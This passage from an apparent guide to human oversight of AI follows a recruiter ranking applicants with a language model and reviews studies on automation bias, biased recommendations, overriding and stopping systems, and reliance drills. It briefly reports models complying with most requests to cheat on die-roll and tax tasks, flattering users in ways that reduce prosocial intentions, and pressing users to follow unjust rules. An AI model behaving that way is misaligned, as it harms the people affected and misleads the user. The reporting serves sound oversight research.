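A formal proof may also differ from the paper that accompanies it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but a mathematician who studied the paper to understand the certified proof would have been studying a different argument.

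Comparing formal statements with the original problems takes expert time, and results now arrive faster than experts can read them. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on 6 October. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42 per cent and noted, four days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI accepts responsibility for the correctness of the proofs in the earlier release, although its models produced the arguments, so a reader who finds a mismatch there can take it to OpenAI.

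Yuen observes that even a perfect certificate doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Someone who only needs to use the theorem can do without the explanation. Most of what the recruiter needs to know can't be checked in Lean, because nobody can write "would make a good shift planner" as a formal statement. She can still use an ordinary program to check the exact parts of her task, such as dates, totals and whether a required document is in the file, and keep her attention for the rest.

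### Why people miss errors they could have found

These procedures only help someone who carries them out, and experiments on automation bias suggest that people often don't. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included critically evaluating AI output. They could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw the advice unaltered, and the other half saw a version in which the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

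Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average and those given altered advice scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The altered advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. Twenty hours of training and the freedom to ignore the advice were not enough to protect the doctors from these errors. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have done better without it.

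Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found the same pattern in people without special training. In three experiments, 1,372 participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and many could consult an assistant that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong, than among people who had no assistant. By these figures, having the assistant raises average accuracy unless it is wrong more than five times in eight. So simply telling people to trust AI less is poor advice. Unless they could tell good answers from bad ones, they would lose more by rejecting the good ones than they gained by rejecting the bad ones.

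People seem to check AI output less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude. When the model produced something that looked complete, such as a document or a small program, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. The differences are small, and some users may have checked the output outside the conversation. But users ought to check tidy documents more closely, because omissions are hardest to see in them.

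People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. The size of the effect may differ for reading summaries, but a recruiter who has found no errors in 150 summaries will probably read the next one less carefully.

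This complicates the checking rule, because the detection rate d depends on the error rate p. In the certificate example, a fall in the error rate from 2 to 0.2 per cent cut the value of a check from 60 euros to 6. If that check relied on a person's attention and her detection rate also fell, from 60 to 40 per cent, the value would be 4 euros. As models improve, the value of human checking therefore falls faster than the models' error rate.

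Time is the remaining obstacle. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct any error they flagged, which meant extra work, accepted more wrong suggestions. A recruiter faces similar extra work if she has to fill in a form each time she departs from the ranking. The study also found that participants who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably than those who favoured automation.

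People also misjudge how long the work takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) timed 16 programmers on 246 tasks. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, partly because they had to review and repair its code, yet they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Programming models have improved a lot since then, so the 19 per cent figure is out of date. But because people can misjudge the time, employers have reason to measure c, the cost of a check, before setting a quota, rather than rely on what staff remember.

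### Remedies that have worked in tests

The best-supported remedy is to make people think before they see or accept the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several designs with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Depending on the design, participants decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, had to wait for it, or had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing an explanation with each suggestion did, though participants still relied on some wrong ones. Mitchell and her co-authors want developers to build in the first design, but the recruiter can decide first without new software. Deciding first also helps her choose which assessments to check, as the calculation about disagreement showed.

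Practice with feedback has helped people catch rare errors. A later paper by Wolfe and colleagues, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), tested several ways to make people miss fewer rare targets. Most failed, but a short burst of practice worked when targets were common and participants learnt at once whether they had missed any. They then stayed alert when targets became rare again. This supports planting known errors among real outputs, as long as the reviewer learns promptly which ones she missed. For example, a recruiter could start the morning by checking ten old summaries, half of them with a fact removed.

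In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This improved performance, but participants whose assistant was wrong still did worse than those who had no assistant. Users at work seldom get feedback that fast. The recruiter may never learn that she turned away a good planner, so her employer would have to create that feedback, for instance by having a colleague read a few rejected CVs each week without seeing the ranking.

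Participants in the study by Buçinca and colleagues gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An employer that chooses software by asking staff which version they like will tend to choose one with which they miss more errors. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so how well the same design protects applicants may depend on who reviews them.

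## Assessing the social and moral consequences of an output

A recruiter can check every line of a summary against the CV and still treat someone unfairly by acting on it. The model that ranked a former shop manager 131st was correct about her two-year gap in employment. That accuracy does not settle whether the gap should count against her, or what would happen to people like her if every employer counted it.

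A user owes other people more than a check for errors, but people disagree about how much more. On the broadest view, she is responsible for every effect she could have foreseen. Others hold developers and deployers responsible for effects built into the system. Still others argue that some effects arise only from many users together and call for collective action. Each view is right about some effects, depending on what the user could have foreseen, what she could have changed, and what she would have had to give up to change it.

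### Effects a user can foresee

*User ethics* (Brouwer and Galletly, 2025) argues that everyone who uses technology is responsible for its impact on others, and should ask whether a use is right even when it is possible and legal. One of its examples is the 3D printer, whose designers probably never imagined that someone would use it to make a working gun. The person who uses a tool often knows more about the likely consequences than the person who made it. For example, the developer of a language model cannot know whether a recruiter will use a ranking of candidates to decide whom to phone first or whom to reject.

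Users also shape the consequences through their instructions, and delegation can make them less scrupulous. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 597 Americans were paid one cent for each point reported over ten die rolls, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to let software do it.

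| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By telling the software what to report for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the software | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The researchers attribute this to the dial and the example data, which let people obtain a dishonest report without telling the software to lie. Ignorance is a less likely explanation, because in a separate check people's most common prediction for each set of example data was accurate. A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and those who delegated behaved in much the same way.

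When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. In the die-roll task, participants asked for no more cheating from a model than from a human assistant, but the models complied more often. Across this task and another about declaring income for tax, human assistants carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, although the researchers paid them to comply. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out roughly 60 to 95 per cent. Newer models may refuse more often. The effect of the dial will probably last longer, because it depends on what people are willing to ask for. The stakes were tiny, and nobody knows whether the same people would cheat over something that mattered.

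A recruiter might well ask a model for "people who will stay for years and never need a day off", even though she is unlikely to tell it to reject mothers. The model could then mark down applicants who have children or have been ill. She is responsible for that result because she can foresee it with a minute's thought and easily reword the request.

The broad view goes too far when it covers every foreseeable consequence. The recruiter can foresee that 199 people will be disappointed, but she does not wrong them if she has considered them fairly. She can also foresee that the model will misjudge somebody. To rule that out, she might have to read all two hundred CVs, which would take nearly seventeen hours at five minutes each. It is reasonable to expect her to read the CVs of the applicants most at risk of unfair treatment, but not to repeat all of the model's work.

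### Effects built into the system

A user has much less chance of correcting a bias in the recommendations themselves. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment, led from the University of Washington, in which 528 people chose job applicants with and without recommendations from a simulated AI. The participants were American adults recruited online, and few were likely to be professional recruiters.

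For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two of the applicants were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so anyone who avoided him had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant picked both white applicants for a well-paid job.

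| What the AI recommended | Chance of favouring white applicants |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% |
| One applicant from each group | 49% |
| Mostly white applicants | 75% |
| Mostly applicants from the other group | 25% |
| Only white applicants | 90% |
| Only applicants from the other group | 9% |

Participants followed the bias in the recommendations regardless of its direction, including for low-paid jobs. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor sometimes followed them.

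The design probably exaggerates how readily a recruiter would follow a biased system. Participants had almost nothing else to separate four equally good applicants, and some of the simulated systems were more biased than any employer would be likely to tolerate. But the equal qualifications also make the result more troubling. Someone who used the recommendation to break a tie never picked a worse applicant, so more careful reading would not have exposed any single choice as a mistake. The unfairness appeared only in the pattern of choices, which a person filling four vacancies could hardly see.

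The best argument for holding developers and deployers responsible is that they choose the model, hold the records and can correct a bias for everyone at once. A user who knows about the bias and continues anyway is still responsible for doing so, but one who has no way to discover it has little duty beyond being willing to report anything odd.

### What Dutch caseworkers could and could not see

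Officials involved in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could see only some of the harm. For years, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded their benefits back, often ruining them financially. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Amnesty International's 2021 report on the case describes software that scored benefit applications for risk and counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials reviewed the applications with high scores, but the system did not show them why a score was high. A caseworker looking at one family's file could not see how much nationality had contributed, or how often the software flagged foreign parents across the country. The authority that chose the system could have found out both.

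Caseworkers could also see some problems without understanding the software. A file might show that the authority was demanding back a whole year's benefits because a parent had left out a signature or underpaid a small contribution. Anyone could foresee that this would harm a family on a low income.

Junior caseworkers had limited power to prevent harm to parents, because the authority interpreted the law so strictly that a small error could cost parents the entire benefit. Caseworkers could object, but objections did not necessarily help. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but the authority did not follow her advice. Junior caseworkers were therefore responsible mainly for how they treated the parents they dealt with and for whether they spoke up. The authority was responsible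 for the hidden scoring and the repayment rule.

Brouwer and Galletly ask whether injustice on this scale would have been possible if the victims had dealt directly with people instead of a system. Software probably made it easier to think of parents as data, but officials devised the repayment policy and courts long upheld it. Adding a sympathetic person to the process would not have been enough unless that person had the power to waive a demand.

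### Effects that many users produce together

If one employer turns down the shop manager for her career gap, she can apply to others, but she may get the same answer everywhere if they all use the same software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers screened applicants with models from one company, pymetrics, which scored people on how they played a set of online games.

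Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation from the software, a higher share than if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, people had to apply for 25 positions to bring their risk of receiving no recommendation below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone in later applications.

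*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that people worry too much about job applicants being excluded when employers share an algorithm. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. Even with a shared algorithm, the runner-up at one firm may be the best remaining applicant at the next. Sharing an algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect. Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that employers who share an algorithm lose the benefit of differing judgements and tend to overlook unusual candidates.

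Their argument about the total number of people without work is convincing, but it is less reassuring for the shop manager, who cares whether she is the one left out each time, and for a bad reason. If every employer uses a model that misreads her CV, none of them is likely to discover the mistake.

The recruiter can foresee this problem in general terms, but she does not know which other companies use the same model. If she stopped using it, she would have far more work and the shop manager would gain one extra chance. *Evaluating the epistemic condition of responsibility for AI*, a master's thesis, argues that individual users often cannot know the long-term effects of their use, and that producing this knowledge is a collective duty. In hiring, employers' associations could ask suppliers how many companies rely on each model, and regulators could give researchers access to the results.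 The recruiter's own share of the responsibility is small. She can support these efforts and avoid criteria that would do serious harm if everyone adopted them.

### Working through a decision

The recruiter can assess the consequences of an output by asking five questions. For the shop manager in 131st place, the answers might be as follows.

1. **What will the recruiter use the output to do?** She plans to interview the top ten and reject the rest, so a low rank means rejection. If she were using the ranking only to decide which CVs to read first, she could stop here.
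2. **Who bears the effect?** The company loses little by overlooking one good planner if it finds another. The shop manager loses a chance to return to work. Others with gaps in their CVs, including carers and people who have been ill, lose out in the same way.
3. **What could the system not know about them?** The model had only the CV and the job advertisement. It did not know why she stopped working or whether she had drawn up staff rotas in the shop. The recruiter can find out about the rotas with a two-line email and has no need to ask about the gap.
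4. **Can they object?** A standard rejection letter would not mention the gap, so the shop manager would have nothing to dispute. The recruiter could give the main reason and the name of someone who will look again, and send the letter before the company fills the post. If she cannot offer this, she should check more carefully before rejecting anyone.
5. **What happens if everyone does the same?** If most employers marked people down for a two-year gap, someone who had nursed a dying parent might never get back into work. The gap also says very little about whether she can plan shifts, so the company loses almost nothing by ignoring it.

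The recruiter therefore tells the model to ignore employment gaps and runs the ranking again. She reads the CVs of the people who move up most and writes to the shop manager about the rotas. This takes perhaps an hour or two.

The answers will not always favour the same decision. Suppose the job legally required recent experience of operating certain machinery. Dropping the criterion about gaps could then put warehouse staff at risk, and the recruiter would have to keep it. She could still tell applicants about it and ask whether they had refreshed their training.

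### What twenty files cannot show

These questions help with people whose circumstances the recruiter can see. They do not reveal a bias that slightly lowers the chances of a whole group. Imagine that a ranking leads to interviews for 30 per cent of the applicants in one group and 20 per cent of those in another, although the two groups are equally qualified. The number of applicants needed in each group to detect the difference is roughly

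n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent when there is no real difference, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size. The rates of 0.3 and 0.2 give 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 applicants in each group.

A recruiter with twenty files, ten from each group, would expect to interview two people from the disadvantaged group and three from the other. In about four out of ten such batches, chance would hide this gap, and the disadvantaged group would do as well as the other or better. Even with all two hundred applicants, evenly divided between the groups, she would have less than a 40 per cent chance of detecting the bias. If the disadvantaged group made up only a tenth of the applicants, she would need about 1,440 applicants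 in total to detect the bias reliably.

A deployer with a thousand applicants in each group would almost certainly detect the difference if it looked in the right place. Bommasani and colleagues applied the American "four-fifths rule", under which a hiring process deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the pymetrics models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones. The rate for Black applicants was 90 per cent of the rate for white applicants, so the software passed.

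When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6 per cent of positions failed the test for Black applicants. These positions had received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains how pooling positions can hide this. If software often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns cancel out in the average. The supplier, pymetrics, tried to remove bias from every model it built, but this did not prevent the problem.

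Testing each job separately leaves fewer applicants in each comparison, so small employers may need to combine several years of similar vacancies. An employer that runs many tests will also get some false alarms. Without the researchers' correction for this, 17.6 per cent of positions would have failed for Black applicants. Employers may also lack the data, since about 60 per cent of the applicants in the study had no recorded race. A gap also does not prove that a ranking is unfair, because one group may have had more of the relevant experience. It is a reason to find out which criterion produced the gap and whether the job needs it.

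The recruiter can't run these tests herself. Her meta-task responsibility for the conditions she works in requires only that she record her decisions accurately and ask whether anyone runs the tests. An employer that has thousands of records but never examines them can't claim that it didn't know.

### Whether to let the model decide what is fair

The recruiter could also ask the model whether it is fair to count a career gap, and do whatever it recommends. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell, 2012) describes an imaginary app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Few people mind depending on a map, but many feel that something is wrong with settling a moral question by looking up the answer, even if the answer is right.

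Philosophers explain the unease in several ways. Someone who adopts a verdict without grasping the reasons for it does not understand the matter any better, and is no better prepared for a slightly different case. Her action may also reveal little about her character, since she would have done the opposite if the app had told her to. Moral verdicts are also harder to check. A recruiter can build up a record of a model's accuracy by comparing its summaries with the CVs, but there is no agreed list of moral answers to compare its verdicts with.

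Users can still rely on a model for facts that matter morally. If an output states that many people with career gaps were caring for relatives, a recruiter can treat that like any other factual claim.

The main argument for deferring to a model on moral questions is that the effects on other people matter more than the user's moral development. An applicant would rather be treated fairly by a recruiter who follows a model than unfairly by one who thinks for herself. This argument depends on how good the models are.

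Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, gave six models and members of the public the same moral cases and asked them to identify what mattered in each, weigh it, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. Nearly 600 people then compared pairs of answers. On twelve cases from published research, no model did worse than the public at any part of the task, and several did better. The researchers then wrote twelve new cases in which the morally important facts were buried among irrelevant details. On these, three of the six models did worse than the public at identifying what mattered.

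A CV is like the new cases because nobody has marked the career gap as the morally important part. But the assessors were ordinary people, so the scores reflect what persuaded them. Professional philosophers did no better than the public by this measure.

The models in that study are now old. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested eight newer ones on 1,000 cases and found that irrelevant changes to a case often altered how many moral considerations a model listed, but had little effect on the content of those considerations. A model could still overlook the same consideration every time. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who worked on the earlier study, now thinks that AI systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he also reports that models tend to press users to comply with rules even when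 the rules are absurd or unjust. If the recruiter's company has a policy against career gaps, a model may defend the policy when it should question it.

The recruiter can't assume that her moral judgement is better than the model's. A more serious problem is that people seem poor at telling when to follow its advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found that participants considered human advisers more trustworthy but were equally persuaded by a language model on everyday dilemmas. The model was just as persuasive whether its earlier advice had been good or bad. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less so. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) likewise found that people followed the advice whether or not it came with an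 argument.

People may follow an AI's answer even when it goes against widely shared moral norms. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted such norms. Answers from an AI that explained its choices swayed them about as much as answers from a human majority.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that flattering advice made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. The flattering model mentioned the other person less often, yet participants trusted it more and rated its answers more highly. A recruiter who asks whether she was right to reject an applicant may therefore get an answer that pleases her but leaves the applicant out.

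She can reduce this risk the way she would check an argument, by asking the model for the applicant's best case without revealing her own view. The model may well raise something she had missed, such as the possibility that an illness explains the gap. If she then decides the point is a good one, the reason becomes hers as well, so she is not deferring to the model and has a reason to offer the applicant.

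Deferring to the model is easier to defend when the recruiter has reason to distrust her own judgement. If colleagues have pointed out that she keeps turning down applicants with foreign names, and the model's assessment gives no good reason to reject the next one, she should not reject him merely because she remains unconvinced. She can invite him to an interview or ask a colleague to decide.

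## Overriding a system, stopping it, and setting limits in advance

A recruiter who has checked a model's ranking and thought about its effects may conclude that the model is wrong about an applicant. Whether that helps the applicant depends on whether the recruiter is right and what she can do next.

### What a person needs in order to intervene

The main purpose of human oversight is to reduce risk, according to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that a person can do this reliably only if she meets four conditions:

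- Causal power: she can change what the system does, or what happens as a result.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and gives other people's interests suitable weight in doing so.

The paper also treats the first three conditions as the conditions for moral responsibility, so it describes an effective overseer as a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Each condition can be met to different degrees, and the degree required depends on the task. A factory robot may need a stop button. For software that recommends university applicants, the overseer may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report problems to the supplier.

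An overseer lacks causal power if the stop button is broken or the organisation ignores what she does. Sterz and colleagues call such ineffective options pseudo-options. A recruiter has one if she can move an applicant up the list on her screen but the software sends invitations from the original ranking. If she can correct the ranking only by delaying two hundred replies, she still has a real option, even if she would rather not use it.

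A recruiter lacks epistemic access if her screen shows each applicant's rank but not the CV. She can also lack it because some outputs never reach her. Some tools pass only doubtful outputs to a person. This saves attention, but *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight then depends on which outputs reach the reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence. If the tool leaves a certificate out of a CV summary and doesn't flag the summary as doubtful, the recruiter never sees that summary.

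Someone who is drunk or severely short of sleep lacks self-control. The same is true of someone whose job is too dull for a normal person to stay attentive, such as watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles that rarely fail. An employer can't solve the problem of a dull job by hiring more disciplined people.

Sterz and colleagues illustrate unfitting intentions with a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He meets the other three conditions, which makes him more dangerous. Conflicting duties are a more common problem. A human resources manager may have to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the ranking. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who look weaker on paper, she can't fully do both. The employer could give the job of correcting unfairness to somebody else.

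A measure that strengthens one condition can weaken another. People who must explain their decisions may pay more attention, but Sterz and colleagues warn that someone who has to file a report after each override may not override an output she knows is wrong. An employer could reduce this risk by asking the recruiter for reasons as often when she follows the ranking as when she overrides it.

### Fewer options and less felt responsibility

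Designers sometimes remove dangerous options to protect people from their own mistakes. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the person in charge. In the experiment, 274 people monitored a delivery drone in ten short videos. Each time the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, the screen displayed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. The correct action was always available until the last video, in which every action led to a crash.

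Participants with one available action chose faster and were correct more often than participants with two, four or six actions. They also felt less responsible for a crash. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another in felt responsibility or accuracy.

As long as people still had a choice, removing bad options therefore did not noticeably weaken their sense of responsibility or improve their decisions. Their decisions noticeably improved only when the software had in effect decided for them. This leads Faas and colleagues to ask whether the law should require a human overseer when the design takes away that person's responsibility and gains little from their involvement.

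Participants could not have prevented the crash in the last video, and they filled in the questionnaire right after it. Those with several actions to choose from still felt more responsible than those with one. People may therefore respond to the appearance of choice, and an employer could make a recruiter feel responsible by giving her two buttons that lead to the same result, even though feeling responsible is different from being responsible. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. Their participants were not trained overseers and no real drone was at risk, so professionals might feel differently.

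### When to override an output

Even when the recruiter has real power to override the ranking, disagreement alone is a poor reason to do so. In the earlier example, where the model is right 95 times in 100 and she is right 80 times, the model is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements, or about 83 per cent.

Suppose the model reports that an applicant has never planned shifts, the recruiter suspects otherwise, and the odds that the recruiter is right are 4 to 19. To make her view the more probable one, the recruiter needs further evidence that is more than 19/4, or 4.75, times as likely if she is right as if the model is. She opens the full CV and finds that the applicant "drew up the weekly rota for 14 staff". Perhaps 40 in 100 applicants with the experience would write something like this, and only 2 in 100 without it, so the line is 20 times as likely if the recruiter is right. The odds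 are now 80 to 19 in her favour, a probability of about 81 per cent, and she should override the model.

The evidence has to be new. If she had already read that line when she formed her opinion, her accuracy of 80 in 100 already reflects it, and she can't count it twice. The line also counts for less if the model's answer took it into account and discounted it for a good reason. She can ask the model which passages bear on shift planning and check whether it lists this one. Feeling certain adds little, since in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people who solved logic problems with ChatGPT were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

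The 83 per cent is an average over two kinds of disagreement, which can differ greatly. For example, only 100 of 1,000 applicants might hold a certain licence.

| | Cases | Model right | Recruiter right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports a licence, recruiter thinks there is none | 55 | 19 (35%) | 36 (65%) |
| Model reports no licence, recruiter thinks there is one | 175 | 171 (98%) | 4 (2%) |

Licences are rare, so many of even an accurate model's "yes" answers are wrong. The recruiter should therefore challenge a surprising answer more readily than an ordinary one, and be especially wary of overriding the model in favour of an unusual answer.

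The two possible mistakes may also differ in cost. Overriding is worthwhile if

P(user right) × harm of following a wrong output > P(system right) × harm of overriding a correct one

With the original odds, the recruiter should override the model only if wrongly following it would do more than 4.75 times as much harm as wrongly overriding it. If she calls an unsuitable applicant, she loses half an hour. If she rejects a suitable one, the applicant loses a chance of a job and the company loses a good planner, which she might count as equal to losing ten hours. That is 20 times the harm of a wasted call, so she should call an applicant she believes the model has wrongly rejected, even though the model is probably right. The same estimates would not justify rejecting an applicant the model recommends just because she has doubts.

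Often she can put off the choice between following the system and overriding it. She can hold back the rejection, ask the applicant about the rota and decide the next day.

### When to stop the whole system

An override corrects only one output, so if the errors have a common cause, such as a faulty update, the model will keep making them. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches how the system performs over many cases and can retrain or redesign it. A third layer of oversight is checking that everyone follows laws and contracts. The recruiter does real-time oversight, and one of her tasks is to alert the people in the other two layers when she finds a problem she can't fix.

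She can use a calculation to tell bad luck from a fault. Suppose about 5 per cent of the summaries normally omit something important, and she finds four that do in a random sample of 20. At the normal rate, fewer than 2 per cent of such samples would contain four or more. She should pause the ranking and report the problem before she reads the other 180.

Some events justify stopping an agent at once, without statistical evidence. The agent might do something it has no permission to do, or start a series of actions that nobody can undo. The person in charge might also no longer know what the agent has already done.

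Gaube and colleagues list two preconditions for intervening. The person must be able to act, and a workable action must be available at that moment. Stopping the system may not be workable. If the recruiter halts an agent after it has sent 80 of 200 letters, she needs to know which 80 went out, and somebody has to write the rest. An employer should plan for this before switching the system on, because staff will hesitate to press a stop button if it leaves the office in chaos.

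### Whether human review improves results

A reviewer who seems to meet Sterz's conditions can still make the results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI.

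The result depended on which of the two was stronger. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Two tasks from a single study show the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
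| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. People who could barely recognise a fake review had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

Most of those systems were older than today's language models, and there were signs that the loss was fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. Newer evidence, however, still shows a loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and will keep adding new ones. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people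 alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone.

The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also measured the AI working alone. The results varied widely. Combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, although this does not prove that dividing it caused the improvement.

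The two comparisons are useful for different questions. If the law or the employer requires the recruiter to decide, she should ask whether the model helps her, and it probably does. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives a recent example. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who did not respond to a claim. Reviewers with an AI tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it, and about a quarter faster.

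The evidence on whether the employer's review improves the model's output is discouraging where the model is better at the task than she is. That is a reason to give her the parts she knows more about. She could judge whether an applicant's plans fit the night shifts and leave the reading of Finnish certificates to the model, instead of checking everything.

A better model does not guarantee better decisions either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI.

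### Testing an arrangement with planted errors

An employer can't determine from average results in other people's experiments whether a particular recruiter improves a particular model's output. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a "reliance drill" to test whether people recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. The employer can plant errors, the canaries mentioned earlier, and count how many the recruiter corrects.

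An evaluation of a reviewer's overrides has to count the correct outputs she changes as well as the errors she corrects. Suppose a model produces 1,000 assessments, of which 20 are wrong, so it is 98 per cent accurate. The reviewer corrects 12 of the errors but also changes 30 correct assessments to wrong ones. That leaves 38 errors, 8 original and 30 new, and accuracy falls to 96.2 per cent. An evaluation that counted only the errors she corrected would miss this decline.

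Review improves accuracy only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

where e is the system's error rate, d is the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of correct outputs that she spoils. With an error rate of 2 per cent and a correction rate of 60 per cent, she can afford to spoil about 1.2 per cent of the correct outputs. She spoiled 3.1 per cent. If the model improved until only 5 in 1,000 assessments were wrong, she would correct three of them and could afford to spoil no more than two of the other 995. As a system improves, a reviewer who occasionally meddles does more harm than good.

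Accuracy counts all errors equally, but an employer may consider some errors worse than others. The 12 errors she corrected may have been unfair rejections, and the 30 mistakes she made may have been unnecessary interviews. If so, her review was worthwhile if an unfair rejection is more than two and a half times as bad as an unnecessary interview.

A useful test needs some care:

1. Use cases to which somebody has established the right answer independently.
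2. Plant the kinds of error that matter, such as omitted certificates, and include some correct outputs that look odd.
3. Have the model alone, the recruiter alone and the two together assess comparable cases. Without all three, the employer can't tell whether she improves the model's output or the model improves hers.
4. Remove the planted cases before anybody acts on them.
5. Tell the recruiter afterwards what she missed and what she wrongly changed.

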